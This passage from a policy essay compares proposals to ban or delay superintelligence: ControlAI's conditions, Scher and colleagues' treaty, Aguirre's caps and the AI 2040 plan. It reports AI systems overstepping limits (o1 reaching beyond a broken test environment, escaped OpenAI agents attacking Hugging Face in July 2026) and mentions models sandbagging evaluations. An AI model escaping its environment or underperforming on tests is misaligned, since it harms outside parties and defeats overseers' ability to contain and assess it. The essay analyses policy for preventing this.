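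Some capable models would need no training licence. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used less than half the compute that would trigger the licence requirement. Regulating such models would depend on the four conditions, which the brief treats as prohibitions that also apply below the thresholds. If a developer broke one, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its AI systems and prosecute it. A safety board inside the regulator could also order a shutdown.

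### No AIs improving AIs

This condition is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion that people could not follow or interrupt. To avoid forbidding every program that helps an AI researcher, ControlAI coined the term "found systems" for AIs, such as ChatGPT, that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing them out as they would a spreadsheet program. The policy bars found systems from a major role in developing other found systems. People may still improve AIs, and handwritten code may still optimise other handwritten code.

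A Narrow Path would forbid a language model from training itself by adjusting its own parameters. It would still let GitHub Copilot, an AI that suggests code, correct a researcher's typos or write trivial functions. It would also let an AI transcribe a meeting about AI development, and let Nvidia use AI to design chips. The chip exemption is a little odd, because a better chip might speed up AI progress more than a lot of AI-written code would.

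The hard cases are in between, such as when an engineer asks a model to draft part of a training program and then edits the draft. Miotti would have companies adopt protocols and teach their staff that self-improvement is dangerous, and he would leave such cases to the courts. The wording of the rule also varies. In its brief, ControlAI says AIs should not improve other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans". "Particularly" implies that the rule covers handwritten systems too, which would undo the exemption.

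In October 2024 a critic who found most of the other conditions reasonable argued that this one is very burdensome and adds little. The critic saw only two dangers that the rest of the plan did not cover: a runaway increase in capability might accidentally produce a dangerous model, or a hostile group might use AI to build one faster. The critic considered the first danger controversial and thought other measures would deal better with the second. Programmers routinely let an AI assistant draft a function and then correct it. A strict line between major and minor help would stop this ordinary work, while a loose one would stop almost nothing, and AI companies would fight either because research is their main business. The critic preferred a less burdensome plan built around tests of whether developers can keep a model under control.

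ControlAI replied that the policy leaves most software alone because it applies only to found systems. This doesn't answer the objection, because the critic's example was a coding assistant that helps to build a language model, and both are found systems. So is nearly every other useful AI product, as someone pointed out in response to ControlAI. The rule would affect most of the work inside an AI company, even though it covers only a small share of the world's software.

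The critic is less convincing about the benefit. The controversy over an intelligence explosion is a reason to discount the value of preventing one, but not to zero. It is also not clear that the other conditions would be enough, because a limit on general intelligence works only if somebody measures a system before it passes the limit, and there might be very little time to do so in an explosion.

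In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) gives a different reason for discounting the danger. He argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the result, just as people have reason to fear systems more capable than they are. If nobody knows how to choose a more capable system's goals, the AI may not know either, and its successor might have no use for it. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most models of the risk assume, and that regulators should focus more on other dangers. But his argument is about what an AI would choose to do, so it does not apply when an engineer tells a model to help build the next one and the model complies.

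Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes AI systems helping to develop their successors as assistants "shepherded by human programmers", and adds that the whole process could become automatic if the trend continues. ControlAI's rule prohibits such help, even under human supervision, if the assistant's contribution is considerable. The condition is already broken, and the size of the danger it addresses remains uncertain. The think tank IFP found in 2026 that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support, but that it is much less clear how far automation would accelerate AI capabilities.

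ControlAI's rule would forbid more than reckless uses of AI. Some AI researchers recommend "co-improvement", in which people and AI systems do research together and improve each other, because they expect it to be faster and safer than leaving an AI to improve itself. The rule would forbid most of this work because the AI would have a major role in it.

### No AIs capable of breaking out of their environment

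An AI's environment is the set of computers, files and networks its developer intends it to use. ControlAI would forbid any system that could escape this environment or reach outside systems. Even access the developer had authorised would be illegal if the regulator judged it too extensive to be safe. The reason is much the same as for self-improvement. Miotti compares an AI that can get out to a prisoner whose ability to open the cell door makes all the prison's other precautions useless.

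Companies would carry the burden of proof. They would have to show that they were not deliberately building systems that could break out of their environment, and design that environment to prevent it. If a model turned out to have the ability anyway, they would have to remove or constrain it, and a model they could not constrain "shouldn't be around". Outside inspectors would decide what counts as a breakout, because a company has an obvious interest in classifying it as something else.

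What counts as breaking out is disputable. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that, during testing, its model o1 was given a computer-security exercise that was broken and could not be solved as intended. The model gained access to the surrounding software, which the exercise did not call for, and finished the task from there without leaving the server. Miotti treats this as crossing one boundary out of several and concedes that people argue over whether to call it breaking out.

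In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Those agents failed the condition, however a regulator worded it. One escaped agent might be a freak result, but hundreds suggest a weakness in how OpenAI trained or confined them.

The July incident also bears on whether a rule is needed. Gus Docker, interviewing Miotti, had suggested that companies might prevent breakouts out of self-interest, since a hedge fund whose trading system exceeded its limits would be in legal trouble. Miotti answered that everyone has an interest in not going extinct, yet the race continues. A company also gains in the short term by giving its agents more access, because they can then do more. He wanted binding rules and saw a strong case for making developers liable for the damage. OpenAI presumably did not want its agents to attack another company, so the incident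 is good evidence that self-interest isn't enough. It is weaker evidence for the rule, because a law can add inspectors and penalties but can't give engineers a way to contain agents if they don't have one.

The condition concerns what a system could do, so a single escape would prove a breach. The absence of escapes is only weak evidence that a system meets the condition, because a model that has never left its environment may be unable to leave or may never have had a reason to try.

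An assistant that can read its owner's email and calendar is a harder case. It has permission, so it hasn't escaped in the ordinary sense. Docker wondered whether such an assistant might use its access to buy itself more computing power. Under ControlAI's brief, the regulator could forbid that access before the assistant did so. But much of an agent's usefulness comes from its access to outside systems. The regulator would in effect be deciding which agents companies could sell, and the brief offers no test beyond "unsafe by design".

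### No unbounded AIs

A system is bounded, in ControlAI's sense, if its developer can say before deployment what it will and will not be able to do. Engineers do this for a bridge when they calculate how much traffic it can carry. If a neural network has learned only from medical images and can only report whether a scan shows cancer, its developer can be fairly confident that it won't hack anything. AlphaFold is also bounded, because it can only predict protein structures. A chatbot is different, because people may still be finding new things it can do a year after its release.

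The safety case is the policy that enforces this condition. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as an organised, evidence-backed argument that a particular use of a system would be safe enough. ControlAI asks for something more specific, a robust argument that the AI will not use the capabilities that concern the regulator. The standard example of such a capability is helping with biological weapons. Miotti would let developers choose how to make the argument, and he hopes they will compete to find better ways.

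ControlAI would require the safety case for development as well as for deployment, which is difficult because much of the evidence about a new model comes from testing it after training. If developers must know the result before training starts, the rule would stop every training run with an unpredictable outcome. By Miotti's own description, that includes the leading general models, so the rule would be close to a halt. If developers need the safety case only by the time training ends, the rule is much easier to satisfy, but the dangerous system may exist by then.

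On either reading, OpenAI's agents of July 2026 were unbounded. A safety case for them would have had to argue that they would not attack a company outside the test, but they did attack one.

As an example of how a general model might pass, Miotti describes one whose developer has kept all chemical data out of its training. He would accept this as proof that the model cannot help with chemistry, provided it has not worked out the subject from its other training data. This is hard to show, because a model trained on a wide range of texts about medicine, cooking and farming has learned some chemistry from them, and the developer would have to prove that it was too little to matter. Questioning the model wouldn't settle it, because a model can perform below its ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Miotti thinks developers could in principle bound general systems once they better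 understand what goes on inside them, but he is much less hopeful about bounding a full superintelligence.

### A limit on general intelligence

The last condition is the ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI states as "AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks." The training licence and a cap on the total computing power of any one data centre would enforce it.

Both measures use compute as a proxy for intelligence, and that proxy is becoming less reliable. Developers have made large gains without extra training compute, for example by better balancing a model's size against the amount of text it is trained on. They can also let a finished model calculate for longer before it answers, which improves the answer but doesn't count as training. One reader of *A Narrow Path* considered this its main weakness, since inspectors watching large data centres will not see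 a better algorithm.

To guard against this, ControlAI would compare AIs with remote workers. Testers would give an AI the same tasks that people do for pay over the internet, and if it outperformed the workers, the regulator would treat it as if it had crossed the compute threshold. Miotti reasons that people can do AI research, so an AI as generally competent as a person could do it too, and much faster. He prefers real work to the usual benchmarks because developers train their models to beat those. He thinks harder benchmarks would not help much, because they rank AIs against one another, while a regulator needs to know how AIs compare with people.

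Nobody has built a superintelligence, so today's AIs satisfy the prohibition. The remote-worker test applies to much less capable systems, but a system that passes it needs a licence rather than being banned. Whether a current model passes would depend on which workers and tasks are used for comparison. A model might write code faster and better than most freelance programmers and still be poor at managing a difficult client over six months. Aguirre's complaint that "human-level" is too vague also applies here. Miotti leaves the details to governments and expects their first attempts to be imperfect.

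He compares what we know about intelligence now with the study of heat before thermometers, when people could only compare temperatures by putting one hand in hot water and the other in cold. With a real measure of intelligence, governments could find the level at which AI becomes dangerous and stop well short of it, as engineers do when they build in a safety margin. But ControlAI places that science in Phase 2, and the limit has to work from the first day of Phase 0. Until the science exists, regulators would have to choose a margin without knowing the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

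### GUARD and the incentives to join

The international institutions of Phase 1 would include an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would monitor stocks of AI chips and check that each country was enforcing the safety conditions. ControlAI also proposes a joint laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Its staff would do more advanced research than private companies could legally do, under the kind of security governments use for military secrets. Once the laboratory had shown its results to be safe, member countries would share them.

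GUARD is supposed to give countries a reason to join and an outlet for ambitions that might otherwise go into national projects. Docker asked whether a country such as Nigeria could count on receiving anything, since a discovery that cures diseases may also help someone cause them. Miotti agreed that a more powerful AlphaFold could help people design new pathogens. GUARD would therefore withhold some results from general use and might release them only to member governments. Nigeria would give up the freedom to build its own systems in return for whatever the laboratory considered safe to share. GUARD would also work closer than any other institution to the line that marks superintelligence, and nobody yet knows how to draw that line.

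In June 2025, Apart Research, an organisation that runs AI safety hackathons, held a sprint for outsiders to look for weaknesses in the plan. One entrant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, examined six policies in turn. The project summary, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, criticises vague definitions, technically unsound capability rules, an unfair licensing system and a lack of planning for rare, extreme events. It also concludes that states need more incentives to sign. Another critique from the sprint questioned the plan's reliance on independent regulators in China.

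These judgments come from one participant in a short event, not from Apart Research, and the summary gives little argument for them. Still, the complaint about definitions is easy to confirm, since a company's lawyers could dispute the meaning of "major role" or "general tasks" at length. The complaint about incentives also has support from the sprint's reviewer, who singled out the lack of reasons to join in Phase 0. GUARD does not solve this problem because it belongs to Phase 1, so countries would have to accept the restrictions before they received the benefits.

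Giftson proposed a moratorium on all general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up, and oversight that begins in the chip factories. According to the summary, even these measures would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. ControlAI maintains that its own, milder measures should prevent superintelligence for that long if governments carry them out correctly.

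## What would an international ban on superintelligence prohibit?

ControlAI would require a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that would forbid most runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in every country that joined. They describe the numbers in its fifteen articles as best guesses that need more study.

The draft legally defines superintelligence as an AI so capable that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test a system against that definition. The articles therefore forbid the steps towards superintelligence, and they presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build it. If a company exceeded the limits without permission to train a model for translating contracts, governments would treat the work as a superintelligence project.

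### Limits on training

Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. A developer would need permission to train one with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal unless the agreement's technical body granted an exemption, for example for self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

Suppose a Brazilian bank wants to use 10²³ FLOP to train a model that answers customers' questions. Before training starts, Brazil has to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or ask for changes. Approval could easily take longer than the training, which a thousand modern AI chips could do in two or three days. The bank may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical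 body can pause the run if the model develops worrying abilities.

Governments cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The agreement would let people keep running such models but forbid anyone to train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP, which is about a fortieth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1.

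Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. This agreement, however, would not require existing models to be deleted, so the most capable models would probably be old ones that nobody could legally reproduce.

Leaving old models in use is safe only if they cannot do much to help build superintelligence. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough for that. AI companies now use their models for a good deal of their research, so a government would have to reconsider that judgement before adopting the text, and might need to control the use of models as well as their training.

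### The sixteen-chip limit

The agreement would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to house the chips in a declared and monitored facility, because developers could otherwise evade the limit on training by using chips that nobody knows about. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

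An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so sixteen of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. During training, chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they run at half their top speed, the cluster performs 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Dividing each limit by that speed gives the time needed to reach it.

| Limit | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training that needs permission | 10²² | About two weeks |
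| Illegal further training of an existing model | 10²³ | About five months |
| Illegal training of a new model | 10²⁴ | About four years |

Scher and colleagues estimate about one week for the lowest limit and two years for the highest. They assume the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, and under their definition of FLOP, each 8-bit operation counts in full.

Sixteen chips are therefore too few to make training an illegal new model practical, because the hardware would be two to four years older by the time the run finished. They are enough for a run that should have had permission, which Scher and colleagues accept because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. It is more worrying that someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could take a powerful existing model and reach the limit on further training in five months. Scher and colleagues say the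 limit might have to fall to eight chips, which would double all these times. They hesitate to go lower because small clusters are hard to find.

### Who would decide, and in what order?

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its first members would be the United States and China. The council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body. In an urgent case, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

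Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it also makes the limits harder to tighten. If a new training method made 10²³ FLOP dangerous, and one of the two governments preferred to leave the threshold at 10²⁴, the lowered threshold would return to 10²⁴ after the thirty days. Other countries, such as Brazil, could only recommend amendments, and the two governments on the council could ignore their recommendations and change the rules without their consent.

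The drafters don't expect governments to accept all of this at once. They sketch six stages, as one possible path and not as a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their governments begin to track chips.
2. The two governments exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs.
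3. They negotiate the limits and test methods of inspection.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on alignment and on the social and political problems that superintelligence would cause.
6. They build superintelligence safely.

The stages have no dates, and no one has to stop training before the fourth stage. This is a problem for people who argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model. The early stages would still be useful, since inspectors need to know where the chips are before they can enforce anything. But companies would keep building better models until the halt began, and those models would stay in use afterward.

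### Why halt for so long?

The agreement would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including the mature science of alignment described earlier, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project that the whole world can monitor. Leaders might also insist on answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. Because the council works by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other was satisfied. The social conditions make this more likely, since a government could always say that unemployment was not yet solved.

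The case for a halt of decades rests mainly on uncertainty about how hard alignment is. A five-year pause would end far too early if alignment takes thirty years of work, whereas leaders could end a longer halt early if it takes only five. Ending a halt early is also likely to be easier than extending one, because companies would spend a short pause preparing to resume. Scher and colleagues add that governments would want years to deal with misuse and other dangers even if researchers solved alignment quickly.

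Many people in AI companies hope to take a shortcut by having AI systems do the alignment research. OpenAI set up a team for this and later disbanded it, and Anthropic has a team working on it. Scher and colleagues concede that the idea might work if developers were much more careful than they are now. But they object that an early AGI may not be able to solve the problem quickly, while a more capable one would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need the early systems to be aligned already, or a way to get honest work out of systems that were not.

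The objection is strongest if alignment needs a single brilliant insight. But much research consists of smaller tasks, such as running experiments and looking for mistakes, and an AI could do many of these long before it could threaten anyone. Faster research helps only if people can tell good results from bad ones, and MIRI doubts that they can. Someone who shares that doubt should want a long halt, while someone who thinks people can check an AI's alignment work has a reason to stop later and for less time.

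### Aguirre's caps, tiers and liability rules

Aguirre would set much looser limits on computation and rely more on courts and regulators. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes that countries cap the total computation behind anything an AI produces at 10²⁷ FLOP. This is a thousand times MIRI's limit, and no developer had trained a system that large when he proposed it in March 2025. He would also limit how fast an AI may run to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100 chips. An AI within the total computation cap might still be dangerous if it could think far faster than the people supervising it.

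Keep the Future Human counts computation more strictly than MIRI does in one respect. Developers often train a small model on a large model's answers, which is known as distillation. Under the rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the small model's total includes the computation that went into the large one. MIRI's definition of a training run covers computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so a developer could argue that the computation used to produce the training data does not count.

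Aguirre admits that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent AGI unless it is very low. For AGI, he therefore applies his test of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is strong only in autonomy, and AlphaFold only in intelligence. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, is his example of strong intelligence in a system that people also use for general purposes. The rules become stricter as the properties combine:

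- A system that is strong in one property needs no permission for training, though regulators may ask for a safety case before release.
- A system that is strong in two needs registration before training, and a safety case and independent audits before release.
- A system that is strong in all three needs a government's approval before training. Before release, its developer must guarantee that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level and show, among other things, that it has a kill switch nobody can remove.

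Aguirre calls this closing the gate to AGI, but his tiers forbid outright only systems that exceed the compute caps. A developer who could prove that an AGI was controllable would be allowed to build it within the caps. Nobody knows how to prove this, so the requirement amounts to a ban as long as regulators enforce it literally. That ban would end if a regulator under pressure from industry accepted a weaker guarantee. MIRI's limit doesn't depend on a regulator's judgment of the developer's arguments, since any run of 10²⁵ FLOP exceeds it.

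A system with two of the properties can also gain the third with little work. A system counts as autonomous if someone can "easily" make it carry out tasks with many steps. An engineer can often do this with a chatbot by connecting it to a web browser and a program that keeps prompting it to continue. Many systems sold as passive assistants might therefore belong in the strictest tier.

Regulation takes years to write, so Aguirre wants legislators to change the liability rules first. Suppose one company releases a system that is strong in all three properties, another hosts it, and the system hacks a bank. Under ordinary negligence law, the bank would have to show that a particular company had been careless, which is difficult when nobody understands how the system works. Aguirre would make liability strict, so the bank would not need to prove carelessness, and joint and several, so it could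 recover its whole loss from either company. The companies would then divide the cost between themselves. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Companies could return to the ordinary rules by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive, small or safe.

Liability would make ordinary disasters expensive for the people who could prevent them, which would probably get the attention of insurers and boards. It gives much less protection against extinction, because no one would be alive to sue. Keep the Future Human concedes that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for large-scale public risks. Aguirre therefore wants judges to be able to halt the most dangerous projects before any harm occurs.

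Aguirre would begin with the United States, which would ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP and could withdraw the request if other countries refused to follow. An international agency would later take over the caps. It could lower them as algorithms improved, or raise them if researchers found something like provable guarantees of safety. He says he would also support *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it would need even more political will than his own plan.

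### The 2023 treaty and the conditional treaty

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty has the same upper limit as MIRI's, 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would require countries to ban possessing or using systems above that limit, as well as developing them. If governments adopted it now, people would have to give up the dozens of existing models that MIRI's would let them keep. Developers working between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to follow safety rules, such as outside audits and security requirements.

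The treaty would also ban AGI and superintelligence regardless of how much computation they took. This covers systems that would fall below any compute limit, but the definition of AGI is open to dispute. The draft defines it as AI with human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and a prosecutor could argue that several chatbots already on sale qualify. The compute limit also has a loophole, because the draft defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, while developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or smaller numbers. A company could claim that these operations do not count, which MIRI's definition would prevent.

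Countries would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. They would also negotiate to create an international agency, which would do its own research on powerful AI. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level and superhuman AI safely.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a much milder approach, a conditional treaty that would let developers exceed a compute threshold if they accepted audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Several of these institutes already exist, so governments could start sooner than under a plan that needs new institutions. Governments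 would also not have to agree in advance that superintelligence is deadly.

The pause depends on tests that are not yet reliable. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can change a model's score considerably, and Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's own institute does not think testing can certify a system as safe. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model is not necessarily dangerous because it passes a test of biological knowledge, though one that fails probably cannot help anyone build a weapon. Answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work. Righetti suggests tests whose results would persuade a policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with an AI's help.

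Until such tests exist, the effect of the conditional treaty depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If auditors must show that a model is dangerous, most models of uncertain safety will go ahead. If developers must show that a model is safe, as Miotti has argued elsewhere, the same uncertainty would stop those models, and the treaty would work much like a halt. The burden of proof probably matters more than the compute threshold, which ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP in proposals for international agreements.

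| Proposal | What it bans | What stays legal | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, further training of existing models above 10²³, and research towards superintelligence | Existing models, small training runs, approved medium-sized runs and specialised AI | The United States and China, by consensus | No fixed date; possible conditions include mature alignment research and strong controls on misuse |
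| Aguirre, 2025 | AI above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | AI tools, and AGI below the caps if its developer can guarantee safety | National regulators, and an international agency for the caps | The agency may raise the caps if safety guarantees allow |
| Miotti, 2023 | Developing, owning or using AI above 10²⁴ FLOP, and AGI or superintelligence of any size | AI below 10²¹ FLOP, and regulated AI up to 10²⁴ | A yearly conference of member countries, and later an agency | When the agency has compelling evidence that it can proceed safely |
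| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Development above a compute threshold without oversight | Development that passes its audits | A network of AI safety institutes | No general halt; institutes pause projects whose risk is unacceptable |

### Could governments restrict research narrowly?

Aguirre and Miotti would respond to better algorithms by lowering the compute limits. Scher and colleagues would also stop people from looking for better algorithms. Their draft restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and into ways of training a model on scattered computers. It also restricts designing more efficient AI chips and finding better ways to manufacture them. Officials would sort this work into controlled research, which they would monitor, and prohibited research, which countries could not allow anyone to fund, teach or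 publish.

Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea", but see no way to do without them, because better algorithms would undermine any limit on computation. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit of sixteen chips would have to drop to one chip in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Governments would soon have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

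Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computation as two years of ordinary progress. A similar jump could make the limits obsolete with little warning. Someone might even find a different way to build AI that needs few specialised chips.

The argument from gradual progress is probably overstated. Researchers achieved the historical rate of progress while they could test their ideas on ever larger training runs. Under the agreement, training runs could not exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and those above 10²² FLOP would have to use approved techniques, so progress would probably slow even if all research stayed legal. The possibility of a sudden jump is harder to dismiss, because a small team can have a good idea without a large data centre.

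Scher and colleagues hope to keep the restrictions narrow by exempting research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general abilities. But researchers often cannot tell in advance whether it will. The Google engineers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, which looked like a particular application. An official reading their research proposal would have had little reason to stop it, and by the time the results came in, the idea would already have existed.

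Alignment research, which the halt is meant to give people time for, raises the same difficulty. Researchers interested in safety helped develop the technique of training models on human judgements of their answers. It made the models better behaved, but it also helped turn them into products that hundreds of millions of people use. An official ruling on that work would have had to either forbid it or allow a large commercial advance.

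A ban on better methods of making chips could hold back smartphones, because factories use some of the same processes to make phone chips and AI chips. This is hard to reconcile with the drafters' hope that the damage outside AI would be negligible.

How many people the restrictions would affect depends on how broadly officials write them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the relevant hardware companies employ around a million. Restricting only the few hundred would resemble the secrecy that already binds weapons scientists, while restricting everyone at the conferences would change a whole academic field. Enforcing the broader rule would mean interviewing researchers and tracking their jobs.

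The closest precedent is American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated information about making atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Nuclear secrecy was also easier to establish than AI secrecy would be, because governments ran the early weapons programmes and held most of the knowledge, whereas AI researchers have published their work for decades.

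A less intrusive rule would let people study and publish what they liked but forbid them to use new methods in any training run above 10²² FLOP. The agreement already limits those runs to a list of approved techniques. The rule would protect most academic work, and inspectors could check compliance at the data centre without questioning anyone about their ideas. But it would not stop someone from using a published method to train a dangerous model below 10²² FLOP or on hidden chips.

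Scher and colleagues suggest that countries begin by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. These restrictions would probably stop much of the steady improvement in AI, which depends on salaried teams and large experiments. They would be least effective against a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers. To stop those people, governments would need a definition of forbidden research broad enough to cover ideas that nobody has had yet.

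## Could superintelligence be delayed to 2040 and then built safely?

Scher and colleagues would ban the publication of methods that make AI much more capable, while the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish such methods. Under the project's Plan A, the United States and China pause all new training, then let companies build stronger AI slowly and in public view.

*AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out the plan, is a year-by-year story with more than a dozen technical supplements. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while other governments behave realistically, which includes cheating when it benefits them.

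### What would the two governments agree to?

The deal's main purpose is to prevent an intelligence explosion. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says AI should keep improving at about the pace of the last two decades.

Each country begins by declaring its chips, and all new training stops while negotiators settle the rules. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and inspectors can trace others through sales records. The chips then move to licensed data centres that auditors from the other country can visit. The project calculates that a government that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion with them. However, *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many team members had different intuitions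 about hidden projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

When training resumes, companies would have to publish what happens in the data centres they use for it. Anyone could read how a company designed and trained its latest model and what values it tried to give the model. Conversations with customers would take place in separate data centres and stay private. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he pushed for this "total research transparency", while some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably do. He expects safety researchers to learn faster if they can see the companies' work. If a company trained its chatbot to favour one election candidate, outsiders could find the evidence in the training records.

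Publication also lets slower companies catch up, which is a goal of Plan A. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and says the world would be better off if they automated those last. Under Plan A, several companies in several countries would reach the same level and sell similar products. They would still keep the weights of their best models secret. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes two reasons for this: a hidden project could use downloaded weights to start an intelligence explosion, and terrorists could remove the safeguards that make a model refuse to help with a biological weapon.

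The number of chips would keep growing. Kokotajlo thinks that larger models of a familiar kind add only a little risk, whereas safety methods that worked on them may fail on a new kind of AI. Extra chips would also make it easier to switch to a safer design. If researchers found one they could control but that needed ten times as much computation, companies with ten times as many chips could adopt it without falling behind. But more chips would also make a renewed race faster, so the deal would let each side destroy the data centres the other had built since signing.

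### What has to happen by when?

Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours and Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten give most of the following sequence.

| Date | Events in the scenario | What must go right |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | AI agents disrupt some professions but still need human managers; AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 election | Voters and candidates take the danger seriously before AI can do AI research alone |
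| 2029 | The American president proposes the deal, China accepts, and new training stops | Engineers have monitoring equipment ready, and inspectors find nearly all the chips |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both governments raise together | Regulators catch dangerous methods, and hidden projects stay behind |
| Mid-2030s | Progress stops at AI as good as the best human experts | The AIs stay confined and do honest work on alignment |
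| 2036–2037 | Only 8% of Americans have jobs | Governments share the new wealth, and the deal survives the upheaval |
| 2040 | People give aligned AIs final control of the most dangerous powers, and the AIs start an intelligence explosion | People can tell that the AIs really are aligned |

The early dates leave little time. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, just before the next American president takes office in January 2029. By his estimate, there is about an even chance that AI will be doing all the research before that president can propose anything. Alexander adds that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's team published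 tentative proposals for domestic rules in August.

Even with the delay, the economy would grow quickly in the 2030s. In the story, it grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and governments later cap growth at one doubling a year. Each American receives a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for rapidly falling prices. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who helped to improve the plan before publication, doubts that AI would spread through the economy so quickly. thezvi, who reports Ngo's view, agrees that the forecast is optimistic but thinks the recommendations would still hold if growth were much slower. That is probably true of the safety measures, but a smaller dividend would give voters less reason to tolerate them.

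In 2040 the AIs take over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents still make policy, but if one tried to launch nuclear weapons during a coup, an aligned AI would refuse. The intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is only to keep the story moving, and that people should let the AIs take until 2100 if they want that long to be sure of their work. Superintelligence could therefore wait, but people would have to be right about alignment at the handover, because they could not count on a misaligned AI to give those powers back.

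Ngo's larger complaint, as thezvi reports it, is that readers can't easily tell which parts of the story are forecasts and which are things to aim for. Larsen pointed to a supplement that sorts them, and thezvi answers that any story has to follow one path out of many. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by a critic of the AI Futures Project, shows why this matters. In the story, the group of nations that runs the deal keeps making wise decisions, such as stopping progress at expert level. That is a reason to think the plan would work only if it is a forecast. If it is an aspiration, somebody still has to design institutions that would decide wisely, even if the supplement labels it correctly.

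### Could expert-level AI solve alignment?

The authors call the AI at the mid-2030s stop "top-expert-dominating AI". Kokotajlo thinks it would be weak enough for people to control with fairly ordinary methods but strong enough to double the economy every year.

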